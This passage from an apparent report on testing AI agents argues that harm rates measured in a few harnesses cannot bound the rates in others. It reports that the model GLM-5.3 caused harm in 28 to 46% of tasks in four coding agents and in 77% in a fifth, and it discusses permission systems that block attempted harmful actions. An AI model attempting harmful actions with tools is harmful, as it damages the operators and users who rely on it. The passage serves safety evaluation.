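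That would already tell operators much more than a chat test, including how often the model attempts harmful actions when it has tools, how much that rate varies between harnesses, and whether one model consistently does better than another. Operators could combine the published attempt rates with the blocking rates of their own permissions, as in the System A example, to get a first guess at their agent's rate of harm. It would only be a guess, because their agent may attempt different actions and the permissions may miss more of them.

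Testing a few harnesses cannot establish an upper limit on the failure rate in others. If a developer tests five, and an operator's harness is a random draw from the same population, there is a 1 in 6 chance that the operator's harness is worse than all five. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 harnesses, and real harnesses are not random draws. GLM-5.3 caused harm in 28 to 46% of tasks in four coding agents and 77% in the fifth, so a developer who had tested only the first four would have seen no rate above 46%.

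How widely the results apply also depends on the kind of harness. The *Guardian Agent Bench* results suggest that one thin wrapper may be a reasonable stand-in for another on ordinary tasks. For full products, a developer would learn more by choosing harnesses with different risky features than by choosing the most popular ones. One might split tasks among several model calls, another might summarize long histories, and a third might read email from strangers. If the model's failure rate jumped in one of them, operators with similar designs would know which part of their own agent to test first.
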